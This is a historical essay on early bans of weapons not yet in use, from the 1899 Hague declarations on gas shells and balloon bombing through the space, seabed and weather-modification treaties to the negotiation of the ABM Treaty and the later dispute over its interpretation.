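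This was an instance of Collingridge's dilemma, which Collingridge described eighty years later. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was not convinced by the case against banning gas. He wrote in his diary that torpedoes struck only armed forces, while gas could kill women and children in towns, but that a layman could hardly overrule the experts. Britain also refused to sign the ban because the vote was not unanimous, but it joined in 1907, leaving only the United States outside the agreement.

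That year, in *Rules of War on Land*, a confidential memorandum for the American delegates to the second Hague conference, Davis reported that nobody had ever invented or experimented with such explosives and that no government seemed to be looking into them.

The 1899 ban covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. In January 1915 Germany fired tear-gas shells at Russian troops in Poland. The shells also held an explosive charge, so their makers could say that spreading gas was not their sole purpose. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The ban arguably did not apply to cylinders, since they are not projectiles, though the Hague rules on land warfare also prohibited poison. Britain released chlorine from cylinders in September. By 1916 both sides were firing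 shells filled with lethal gas, which the ban plainly covered.

Better wording would probably not have saved the 1899 ban on gas shells. Germany wanted to break the deadlock in the trenches. Its argument that the ban didn't cover gas released from cylinders made its first gas attack easier to defend, but it abandoned that argument as soon as shells worked better.

Mahan had wanted to wait for evidence, but three years of gas warfare did not settle his question, and supporters of gas still wanted more time. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, later defenders of gas built on his argument, saying that its early use had been crude, that artillery had still been inaccurate, and that stronger agents such as lewisite had arrived too late to be proven.

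### Bombs from balloons

Armies had used balloons since 1794, mostly to observe the enemy. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, the French sent up 64 to carry messages, and the politician Léon Gambetta escaped in one. But nobody could steer balloons properly, and they could carry only small loads.

Russia proposed the ban on bombing from balloons. Its delegate said that the existing means of injuring an enemy were sufficient, and a French general added that the bombs might hit civilians. A subcommission voted almost unanimously to make the ban permanent.

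A week later Captain William Crozier of the United States, who had voted for the permanent ban, asked the delegates to reconsider. He agreed that existing balloons should not drop bombs, because explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he argued that a steerable airship could strike the right point at the critical moment of a battle, shortening the war and sparing everyone else. He saw no sense in permanently banning such a weapon before anyone had experience of it. He proposed a five-year ban, which states could extend if the weapon still looked bad. Russia tried unsuccessfully to make it ten years, and the conference adopted the five-year ban unanimously, though Britain later declined to ratify it.

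The 1899 *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", so it would have applied to aeroplanes. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, dates its expiry to 4 September 1905. Davis dates it to July 1904, apparently counting from signature. On either date, the ban had expired before the second Hague conference met in 1907.

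By the second peace conference, airships were flying. While the delegates were meeting, they heard that a German one had flown at thirty miles an hour. The French army's *La Patrie* had manoeuvred at a military review, and France's prime minister and war minister had spent two hours aboard it over Paris. Belgium proposed another five-year ban. Britain, which now worried that aircraft would undermine its naval supremacy, wanted the ban to last until a third peace conference. Russia, which had made the original proposal, voted against, along with France and Germany. Japan abstained, explaining that it saw little use in binding itself when the other great military powers disagreed.

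The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, but most great powers never ratified it. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia among the important states that stayed out. Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify. Britain ratified in November 1909, according to a note on the British foreign ministry's copy (FCDO, *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1907). The United States was the only other great power to ratify, and the two countries have not fought each other since. The renewed ban was to last until the end of a third conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force.

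Delegates to the 1907 conference did agree on one lasting change to the rules on land warfare. The rules already forbade attacks on undefended towns, and the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to cover attacks from the air. France argued that aircraft needed no further regulation. The rule did not specify whether a city with soldiers or arms factories in it counted as "undefended".

Davis had assured the American delegates that no modern government had seriously proposed to bomb an enemy from balloons. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane on Ottoman positions in Libya. Italy had accepted the 1899 ban but not its renewal, so it broke no agreement on bombing from the air.

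Without Crozier's time limit, the ban might have lost American, French and British support in 1899, and states that built airships could still have withdrawn from it later. But the limit meant that governments had to decide again just as the weapon began to look useful, and by then any government with a good airship had a reason to refuse to renew the ban.

### Do failed bans help later ones?

Some scholars of international law would judge a ban both by its effect on the weapon and by what later negotiators built from it. People who want to restrict a new weapon usually argue from existing rules, and once states have accepted that a weapon needs rules, they may break or rewrite them but seldom go back to having none. An early ban can therefore help to restrict similar weapons that its drafters never imagined, even if the drafters were cynical or the ban itself failed. These scholars argue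 that although armies have begun to use crude autonomous weapons before any ban, campaigners' definitions could still be used in a later treaty.

The strongest evidence that the early bans had a lasting influence comes from bullets. In 1898 members of the British parliament asked whether the dum-dum bullet broke the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The government could answer that the bullet did not explode, but had more trouble denying that it broke the declaration's spirit. At The Hague in 1899, the president of the relevant commission answered British objections by pointing out that Britain had accepted similar language in 1868. All three Hague declarations cite St Petersburg in their preambles. The principle against needless suffering in the St Petersburg preamble has lasted better than the declaration's specific ban on explosive or incendiary projectiles under 400 grams. It became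 part of the general rules of land warfare, and campaigners and Pentagon lawyers were still arguing over it when they turned to blinding lasers.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", without the 1899 declaration's references to projectiles and their sole purpose. Its drafters had evidently learned from the gas attacks of 1915, but it is hard to say how much the 1899 text influenced them and how much their memory of the war did.

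Aerial bombing was a much harder test for arms control. By the end of the First World War every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities. A commission of lawyers drafted the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which would have forbidden bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34 the United States proposed abolishing bombers, and others objected that a country could turn its airliners into bombers. Britain, France and Germany promised in September 1939 to spare civilians, but by 1945 air raids had killed hundreds of thousands of them in Germany and Japan alone.

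Defenders of early rules reply that the old norm never quite disappeared. When France bombed German factories in 1915, it explained that they were making poison gas. The League of Nations invoked the unratified 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. A Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977, a protocol to the Geneva Conventions finally set binding rules for air attacks on land targets.

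These examples show that governments felt a need to justify themselves, but not that the rules saved any city. The negotiators of the 1977 agreement knew what had happened to Coventry, Dresden and Hiroshima, and would probably have wanted such rules even without the 1899 balloon ban. Bombing had also become more accurate, so air forces gave up less by promising to aim at military targets. Crozier had predicted that better aircraft would confine the damage, but they did not do so for about seventy years.

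Early rules can also do harm. *Humanitarian Calculus*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, concludes that accusations of using dum-dum bullets contributed to escalation in the First World War. The accusations made powerful propaganda because the bullets were illegal. Chas raises a separate concern, that by condemning one bullet the delegates made others look acceptable, even though they could wound just as badly.

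A larger problem is that the argument is nearly impossible to refute. If a ban fails, its defenders can always say that negotiators may yet use it, and they can count almost any later treaty on a related subject in its favour. Submarines are a useful test case because states repeatedly tried to regulate them. In 1922, 1930 and 1936, naval powers drew up rules requiring submarines to stop a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. No major navy followed these rules in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated them but did not punish him for it. Watts writes that submarines today operate under few if any rules beyond those that apply to all weapons.

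## What did the treaties on space, the seabed and weather modification prevent?

During the Cold War, states agreed to three more early bans, this time mostly on things nobody had yet done: the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Seabed Treaty of 1971 and the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977. The 1977 convention forbids its parties to attack each other by manipulating nature, for example by causing storms or floods. No state is known to have broken any of them.

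Critics say the treaties banned what nobody wanted. Scharre and Lamberth find that most successful weapons bans concern weapons that were not very effective, but they think it too simple to say that states never give up a useful weapon. Testing the critics' claim requires asking what governments would probably have built without each treaty. The claim fits the Seabed Treaty well. It fits the other two less well, because the Soviet Union deployed a weapon closely related to the orbital bomb, and American officials believed for years that they could use the weather as a weapon.

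### Nuclear weapons in orbit

By the early 1960s both superpowers had set off nuclear explosions in space and could have put a nuclear warhead into orbit. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites. *A Security Regime for Outer Space* (West and Doucet, 2022) presents the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in space as a response to such disasters. The ban covered only explosions, so a state could still station a bomb in orbit.

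A bomb in orbit would have been a poor way to attack a city. A satellite in low orbit circles the earth about every ninety minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so it passes near any one target only a few times a day, whereas a missile in a silo can reach the same target within about half an hour of an order. Nobody could have repaired a bomb in orbit, and a faulty one might have come down anywhere. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from doing so, and the Outer Space Treaty later made this a legal obligation.

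Article IV of the treaty forbids parties to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the earth, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon. The treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit around the earth, so the Soviet Union did not break it in 1974 when it launched Salyut 3, a military space station armed with an automatic cannon. Long-range missiles are also legal, because their warheads pass through space without going into orbit.

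Parties may visit each other's installations on the Moon, but they have no right to inspect satellites. Radar and telescopes can track a satellite without showing whether there is a warhead inside.

The Soviet Union took advantage of the word "orbit" in the space treaty. In 1962 it had begun developing the R-36O, a missile that would put a warhead into low orbit and then fire a braking rocket to bring it down before it had completed a full orbit. Americans called this a fractional orbital bombardment system. It could attack the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north.

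On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters about the system. He said it did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the test vehicles had apparently carried no nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had considered a similar weapon some years earlier and decided it did not need one, because an ordinary missile was more accurate and could carry a heavier warhead.

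From 1969 the Soviet Union kept 18 launchers for fractional orbital missiles in Kazakhstan. It retired them by 1983. By then American infrared satellites could detect a missile launch wherever the missile was heading, so the southern route no longer offered much surprise. The 1979 SALT II agreement would have banned these missiles by name, but the US Senate never approved it, and no such ban is in force today. In 2021 a senior American general, John Hyten, said that China had sent a missile around the world, releasing a glider on the way. China said it had been testing a reusable spacecraft.

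The Soviet launchers show that one superpower wanted at least some of what an orbital weapon could do and paid for it, but not that it would have kept bombs in orbit permanently without the treaty. A missile on the ground was easier to maintain and control, and the Soviet Union had chosen that design years before the treaty. It might still have orbited a few bombs for prestige. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pointed out that the rockets that carried cosmonauts could carry other loads to any place on earth. Even a few bombs in orbit would have put the United States under pressure to respond, and each side would have had reason to fear the other's satellite launches. The treaty probably prevented that kind of competition rather than a large orbital arsenal.

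### The weapon Russia is accused of developing

In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing, but had not deployed, an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty. American officials later described it as a satellite designed to carry a nuclear device. President Vladimir Putin denied the accusation and said that Russia had always opposed nuclear weapons in space.

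American officials have linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. They did not claim it carried a warhead. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under heavy radiation. Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, replied in May 2024 that the radiation in that orbit was not strong enough for the accelerated tests Russia described.

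An orbiting nuclear weapon would be more useful today than in 1967, because there are now thousands of satellites to attack. Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, an American network with too many satellites for Russia to shoot down one at a time. A nuclear explosion could disable many at once. It would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, which is a strong reason not to use the weapon, though perhaps not a reason against having it as a threat. If the accusation is right, a ban that required the superpowers to give up little in the 1960s now forbids something that one of them wants.

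In April 2024, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and call on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said it wanted a ban on every kind of weapon in space, which it had proposed with China in an amendment that failed. West and Doucet judge that more than forty years of UN efforts on arms control in space have largely failed, so Russia committed itself to little by offering a broader ban.

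The dispute also exposed the treaty's lack of inspections. The American case rests mostly on secret intelligence, and Russia can deny it without showing anyone a satellite. Article IV does not forbid Russia from developing the weapon on the ground, but it does make launching one plainly illegal. So far, Russia says it respects the rule and has not withdrawn from the treaty, which it could do with a year's notice.

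### Missiles on the ocean floor

In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, progress in oceanography had made governments fear that others would build military bases there, including sites for launching nuclear weapons. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency soon proposed banning nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* shows that senior officials discussed the proposal in 1968.

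In April 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the idea in a paper attached to Ware's *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security* (1969). They had no seabed missile programme to protect, but they worried about "possible future US strategic nuclear programs". They argued that scientists did not yet understand the oceans well enough for anyone to know what the country would be giving up. Captain Mahan had opposed the ban on gas shells in 1899 for much the same reason.

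The Chiefs also thought the treaty would favour the Soviet Union, which had more land for missiles and poorer access to the deep ocean. They doubted that the United States could detect cheating, citing a CIA intelligence estimate from August 1968.

The Chiefs feared cheating but did not want inspections. The United States had more military and commercial equipment on the seabed than any other country, including fixed devices for tracking submarines. Inspectors could have asked what each American device was for, while the Soviet Union was thought to have little or nothing there to inspect in return. Ware acknowledged that this position reversed the department's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection.

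Other officials thought it was riskier to stay out of the negotiations. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach had already urged the Pentagon to support an American proposal, because it would give Washington "some chance of directing the debate" (*Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach) to the Deputy Secretary*). In March 1969 the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty in Geneva. By May the State Department was telling its negotiators to present an American draft before the session ended and so draw attention away from the Soviet one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969).

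The Soviet draft would have banned every military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from shore and opened all installations to inspection by any party that granted the same right. It would have ended the American submarine-tracking network. The American draft banned only weapons of mass destruction, beyond three miles. The two governments agreed on a joint text in October 1969 and revised it three times after other countries raised objections, many of them about the rights of coastal states. The final text banned only weapons of mass destruction, as the United States had proposed, but used the Soviet limit of 12 miles. The UN General Assembly approved it in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2.

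Article I, in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971), forbids parties from putting nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor, along with structures "specifically designed" to store, test or launch them. It does not cover submarines, and the United States held that a submarine lying on the bottom still counted as a ship. A coastal state may also put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own shore. The ban does not apply beneath its territorial waters, so it could let an ally put weapons there. The Joint Chiefs had asked for this option in 1969.

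Any party may observe another's activities on the seabed outside the coastal zone, as long as it does not interfere. If it remains suspicious, the two must consult, and further steps, including inspection, depend on what they agree. American negotiators argued that this was enough because a launching site would be large, its construction would be hard to hide, and no government would break the treaty to install only one or two weapons. According to FAS, they said violations would be "readily observed". The Joint Chiefs had told the US government that American means of detection were inadequate. Both could be right if small devices were hard to find and only large ones mattered.

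The seabed treaty may have banned missile sites that nobody would have built. Missile submarines had been on patrol since 1960, and they were hard to find because they kept moving. A fixed site could not have moved once an enemy found it, and crews would have struggled to service it.

The US Navy studied related ideas. System Planning Corporation's *An Assessment of Small Submarines and Encapsulation of Ballistic Missiles* (1980) surveys work from 1964 to 1975 on sealing missiles in watertight capsules and releasing them underwater, mostly from submarines. The engineers needed no scientific breakthrough, but the most important studies, in 1969, favoured ordinary missiles without capsules because these carried less technical risk. The survey also found no reason to expect a cost advantage over Trident-type submarines.

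In 1974, two years after the Seabed Treaty took effect, a Navy study proposed a small, slow submersible that would sit on the bottom with missiles stowed outside its hull. Since it could move, the treaty would probably have allowed it. The United States never built it, so the Navy probably wouldn't have built the kind the treaty banned, even without the treaty.

Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives such weapons more importance. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) draws on new research on deep-sea launch systems and weather weapons to argue that a leading state accepts early limits when it suspects its lead will be short. The Joint Chiefs' paper fits this only in part. The Chiefs believed the United States was ahead in mobile undersea systems, but they concluded that it should keep those systems out of the treaty, and it did. The White House, which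 overruled them on whether to have a treaty, may have seen the matter differently. President Nixon's stated aim in March 1969 was to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start".

The parties met in 1977 and declared that the treaty had been effective. That was generous, because nobody seems to have tried to break it in its first five years. They had also promised in Article V to negotiate further limits on a seabed arms race, but they have never agreed on any. The nuclear competition under the sea took place in submarines, which the treaty did not restrict.

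### The weather as a weapon

Rainmakers usually drop silver iodide or dry ice into a cloud containing water that is below freezing but still liquid. The particles help the water freeze into crystals, which grow until they fall as snow or rain. The method can't make rain from a clear sky, and it is hard to know how much would have fallen without seeding.

The US military had larger ambitions. *Can they control the weather?* (Canfil, 2024) describes them using hundreds of pages of declassified American documents. In 1954 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, declared that whichever nation controlled the weather would control the world. Officials explored ways to create lightning, volcanoes and earthquakes, and to change the atmosphere to ruin harvests or cause cancer. Most of the practical research was on rain and hurricanes.

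Between 1967 and 1972, US Air Force planes seeded clouds over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in Operation Popeye, which aimed to lengthen the monsoon and turn the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route, to mud. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told the president that one experiment had set off a landslide that killed scores of enemy soldiers. Newspapers began to expose the programme in 1971. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird assured Congress that nobody was seeding clouds in Vietnam and later had to apologise. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* describes the secret briefing in 1974 at which Senators Claiborne Pell and Clifford Case finally heard the details.

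Canfil found that the United States supported a treaty more out of fear of the Soviet Union than to save face after this scandal, the motive many people have since assumed. In 1971 Nixon's advisers believed that rainmaking techniques were available or soon would be, and that the United States could use hurricanes in war by the end of the decade. Even after the press reports, the White House sought ten times as much money for Project Compatriot, a programme of further experiments.

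American confidence fell in late 1972, when intelligence agencies came to think the Soviet Union was probably ahead. The CIA estimated that the Soviet programme was six times as large as the American one and that Soviet scientists knew at least as much. They were behind only on hurricanes, by five to seven years.

In Canfil's account, US officials could either spend far more in the hope of staying ahead or agree with Moscow that neither side would pursue the worst of these weapons. A treaty also let them protect the rainmaking and fog-clearing skills the Air Force had gained from Operation Popeye. By 1974 they favoured a ban, and the Soviet Union was willing.

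This evidence is persuasive about what officials believed, but it doesn't quite show whether they were moved by fear or embarrassment. The Senate had voted by 82 to 10 in July 1973 to ask for a treaty, so political pressure was growing in the same months as the concern about Soviet research. The CIA still judged the United States to be ahead on hurricanes, the weapon that sounded most frightening, so officials may have worried more about how soon the Soviet Union would catch up than about losing the race.

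The parties to the 1977 convention promise not to harm another party with environmental modification techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" (quoted in Cabinet, 2001). Because the wording uses "or", any one of these effects is enough. The negotiators recorded separately that "widespread" meant an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season, and "severe" meant serious disruption or harm to people, resources or property.

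An operation like Popeye, which was meant to prolong the monsoon over much of a region, would arguably break this rule today, but clearing fog from an airfield or making one road muddy for a day would not. The convention bans only the use of such weapons, so parties may still develop them and may modify the weather for peaceful purposes. Air University's *Geoengineering and Security in the Indo-Pacific* warns that a state could therefore claim peaceful intent for almost any project to change the climate. The convention protects only the 78 countries that have joined it.

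A party that suspects an attack can ask for a committee of experts to examine the facts, or complain to the Security Council, but it would have trouble proving its case. In October 1947 American scientists dropped dry ice into a hurricane off Florida, and the storm then turned and struck Savannah, Georgia. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel laureate who led the project, claimed credit for the turn, and residents threatened to sue. Scientists now think natural winds steered the storm. A government hit by a flood would find it even harder than Langmuir did to tell whether people had caused it.

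Nobody has been able to make the most frightening weather weapons work. Bunk's *Why It's So Hard to Bust the Weather Control Conspiracy Theory* notes that attempts to alter monsoons or hurricanes significantly have so far failed. The main American hurricane project ended in 1983, after researchers had found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work well, and that storms often undergo the changes seeding was supposed to cause without any intervention.

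Canfil suggests that weather control is still primitive partly because of the convention. That is hard to accept for hurricanes, because the convention allowed civilian research and any country with a stormy coast had good reason to fund it. American research continued for six years after states signed the convention.

The convention more plausibly prevented repeats of Operation Popeye and spending on weapons that would have fallen short of expectations. Rainmaking was cheap and already in use, and the Air Force thought it worked, so American officials did give up something they wanted, even though most of it would have proved physically impossible. Canfil knows of no weather programme since 1977 with a hostile purpose.

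### A ban on radiological weapons that failed

States have never agreed on a treaty banning radiological weapons, even though there was little demand for them, so low demand is not enough to secure an early ban. These weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The US Army tested some in Utah around 1950 and lost interest. Radiation strong enough to stop soldiers quickly would endanger the people handling the weapon, and the most intensely radioactive materials decay in storage.

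In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty to the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. It would have banned developing, producing, stockpiling and using radiological weapons, a much wider range of activities than the weather convention bans. Neither government was known to have radiological weapons in service.

The committee worked by consensus, and its other members wanted something in return. Sweden argued that the most likely way to spread radiation in a war was to bomb a nuclear power station, and asked for a ban on such attacks. That demand became more urgent in June 1981, when Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union did not want to settle the question in this treaty. Several non-aligned countries objected that the draft explicitly exempted nuclear weapons, which might make them look acceptable. They also resented spending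 time on a weapon nobody had while the superpowers added to their nuclear arsenals. The talks continued into the early 1990s without producing a treaty.

The superpowers had met similar resistance over the seabed, but they could satisfy most coastal states by redrafting the treaty. In the talks on radiological weapons, other governments wanted concessions on nuclear power stations and nuclear disarmament, and neither superpower had much reason to make them in order to ban a weapon of so little use.

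Radiological weapons are not banned, but no army is known to have deployed one. Iraq tested radiological bombs in 1987 and gave them up because the radiation was too weak. The seabed might likewise have stayed free of nuclear missiles without a treaty.

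## How did the ABM Treaty restrict missile defences that had not been built?

The superpowers wanted missile defences far more than they had wanted missiles on the seabed, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 still limited their ground-based systems to a few sites. It also banned several kinds of defence that neither had built, including interceptors in orbit. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and is now paying companies to develop space-based interceptors.

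### Why limit a defence?

Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other could still retaliate. If one side builds a defence, the other may add warheads to make sure enough get through.

Suppose country A thinks it must be able to land 200 warheads on country B, and B builds 100 interceptors. A can't test B's interceptors, so its planners assume each one will destroy a warhead, and they add 100 warheads. If half the interceptors missed, an attack with all 300 warheads would land 250 on B, 50 more than before B had a defence. B might then build more interceptors, or more missiles of its own.

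Even a weak defence could make striking first more tempting. If country A had 1,000 warheads, country B's hundred interceptors would hardly matter against a full attack. But if B struck first and destroyed 900 of the warheads, its interceptors might stop many of the remaining 100.

The two governments made the first of these arguments in the preamble of the ABM Treaty, writing that limits on missile defence would help in "curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, defended the treaty to Congress on the same grounds. In May 1969, however, he had told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", according to documents collected in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001). A ban would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike, and Kissinger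 thought a president who feared heavier retaliation might be less resolute in a crisis.

### Two systems that few people trusted

The Soviet Union began deploying missile defences before the United States did. In December 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Johnson, in the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), that the Soviets had started to deploy one system around Moscow and perhaps a second type elsewhere. By August 1970 they had cut back their plans for Moscow. The CIA thought this was probably because a determined attacker could send more warheads at once than the system could handle or make it run out of interceptors.

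The American system, Safeguard, also used nuclear-armed interceptors. In 1969 Nixon proposed 12 sites to defend against accidental launches and a small Chinese attack, and to protect some of the country's Minuteman missiles in their silos. The Senate split evenly over it that August, and the vice president broke the tie.

Officials inside the White House had doubts too. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff reported that, against the worst Soviet threat expected in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save "only about 10 Minutemen more than no defense at all", out of the roughly 1,000 the United States had. The administration conceded in its briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), that Congress would not fund the full system "under any circumstances" and that a better defence for missile silos was "only a concept", years from deployment. Kissinger admitted privately that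 he had "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites American negotiators were demanding.

### From Glassboro to Moscow

In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and asked for a date to begin talks on missile defence. Over lunch McNamara urged Kosygin to agree to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension and was "still shocked" that McNamara had called them cheaper than defensive ones, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, probably from 1968. Johnson said he had held off fully developing a missile defence to give talks a chance. Kosygin would not set a date while the Vietnam War continued.

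The strategic arms talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In recollections published by PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev said that at first the United States mainly wanted to limit defences, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit offensive weapons, in which it was behind. Burr's documents show that these positions soon shifted. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, already worried in the first round that missile defences were destabilising. A year later, with talks on a comprehensive agreement stuck, the Soviet Union was pressing to deal with defences first.

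The White House agreed to a strict limit partly by accident. In April 1970 it proposed that each side be allowed to defend only its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected the Soviets to refuse, and that a refusal would have helped the White House ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviets liked the idea, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that Congress would find out.

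The Americans spent most of the next two years trying to get more than they had first asked for. In March 1971 they proposed that the United States have four sites at its missile fields and the Soviet Union have one at Moscow, which the Soviet delegates thought absurd. They then tried three to one and two to one. Kissinger claimed not to understand how he had come to accept the capital-only option.

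By then, opposition to the Vietnam War and weak support in Congress for missile defence had put the White House under pressure to reach some agreement, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). Kissinger negotiated in secret with the Soviet ambassador, and in May 1971 Nixon announced that the two countries would work out an ABM agreement alongside a temporary freeze on offensive missiles.

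The delegations worked out which sites each side could defend in April 1972, on a flight back from a trip to Lapland. Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, suggested that each side could defend its capital and one missile field. A few days later in Moscow, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read the idea out to Kissinger as a response to an American proposal. Kissinger was annoyed that Garthoff had suggested it first, but accepted. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 26 May.

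### Limits on existing systems

Article III allowed each country two sites, each with a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that together they could not protect a whole region. In 1974 the two governments agreed to allow only one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow and the United States its site in North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

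Other rules made it harder for either side to build a nationwide defence quickly. Interceptors need large radars, which take years to build and are easy to see from space. The treaty therefore limited the radars at each site and required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, facing outwards. It also banned both sides from upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down long-range missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

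### Limits on systems nobody had built

In July 1971 the American delegation asked Washington whether the treaty should cover future technology. The delegates themselves disagreed. J. Graham Parsons of the State Department acknowledged that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers" science fiction, but sympathised with Pentagon colleagues who thought it unwise to block new technology by treaty. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, wanted to cover "all conceivable systems for countering ballistic missiles".

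Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's political-military bureau, argued that a treaty that limited one type of defence and left the others free would end up "heating up rather than damping down the arms race". The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions, as they had with the seabed. Kissinger wanted to postpone the question because future systems would not be an "operational problem" until the 1980s. But David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, supported a ban, and Burr thinks his support may have been decisive. Three days after the officials met, Nixon told the delegation to seek a ban.

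The administration was most willing to ban the defences it had invested least in. Nixon made an exception for lasers at fixed sites on land, which American researchers were already working on. He ordered the delegation not to discuss future systems in detail, in case doing so drew Soviet attention to the laser work.

In Article V, the two countries promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The same ban covered launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly. In a separate statement, they ruled out interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead, though they did not restrict such warheads on offensive missiles in the same talks.

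Article V allowed research. American officials told the Senate in 1972 that its ban on development began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. That was also roughly when the other side could begin to observe the work by satellite.

The Soviets accepted the ban on mobile systems fairly easily but objected to a general clause on future technology. In November 1971 one of their negotiators, Aleksander Shchukin, complained that "prohibiting something unknown" would make the subject of the treaty uncertain, and that no serious treaty had ever done so. Ten days later he asked why the treaty should forbid new components that did the same job more cheaply.

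One way the negotiators restricted defences that had not been built was to define an ABM system by its purpose. The treaty describes it as a system to counter long-range missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Garthoff suggested the word "currently" so that the definition would also cover components that did not yet exist.

Second, they put the rule on future technology in a side document, the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). Under Agreed Statement D, if anyone created defences "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two governments would discuss limits on them and amend the treaty to include what they agreed. Article III banned every deployment it did not expressly permit, so neither government could deploy a new kind of defence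 until both agreed to allow it. The parties to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had also promised to consult about later inventions, but they could use them in the meantime.

*Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (Ford, 2021) describes the 1972 agreements as mainly limiting the scale of armament rather than its type. That is true of Article III, but Article V and Statement D limit the type.

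### Star Wars and the broad reading

Kissinger had roughly predicted when future systems would become a problem. In March 1983 President Reagan called for technology to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and in early 1984 his administration set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Its researchers studied lasers, orbiting interceptors and other defences. Article V prohibited testing many of these outside the laboratory.

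In October 1985 the administration announced that the treaty was less strict than previously thought. Its lawyers argued that if the list in Article II limited ABM systems to interceptors, launchers and radars, then Article V banned only space-based versions of those three. Lasers would come under Statement D, which refers to systems that "are created in the future" and so seems to imply that the parties may create them. On this "broad" reading, the United States could test a laser in orbit and would have to discuss it with Moscow only before deploying it.

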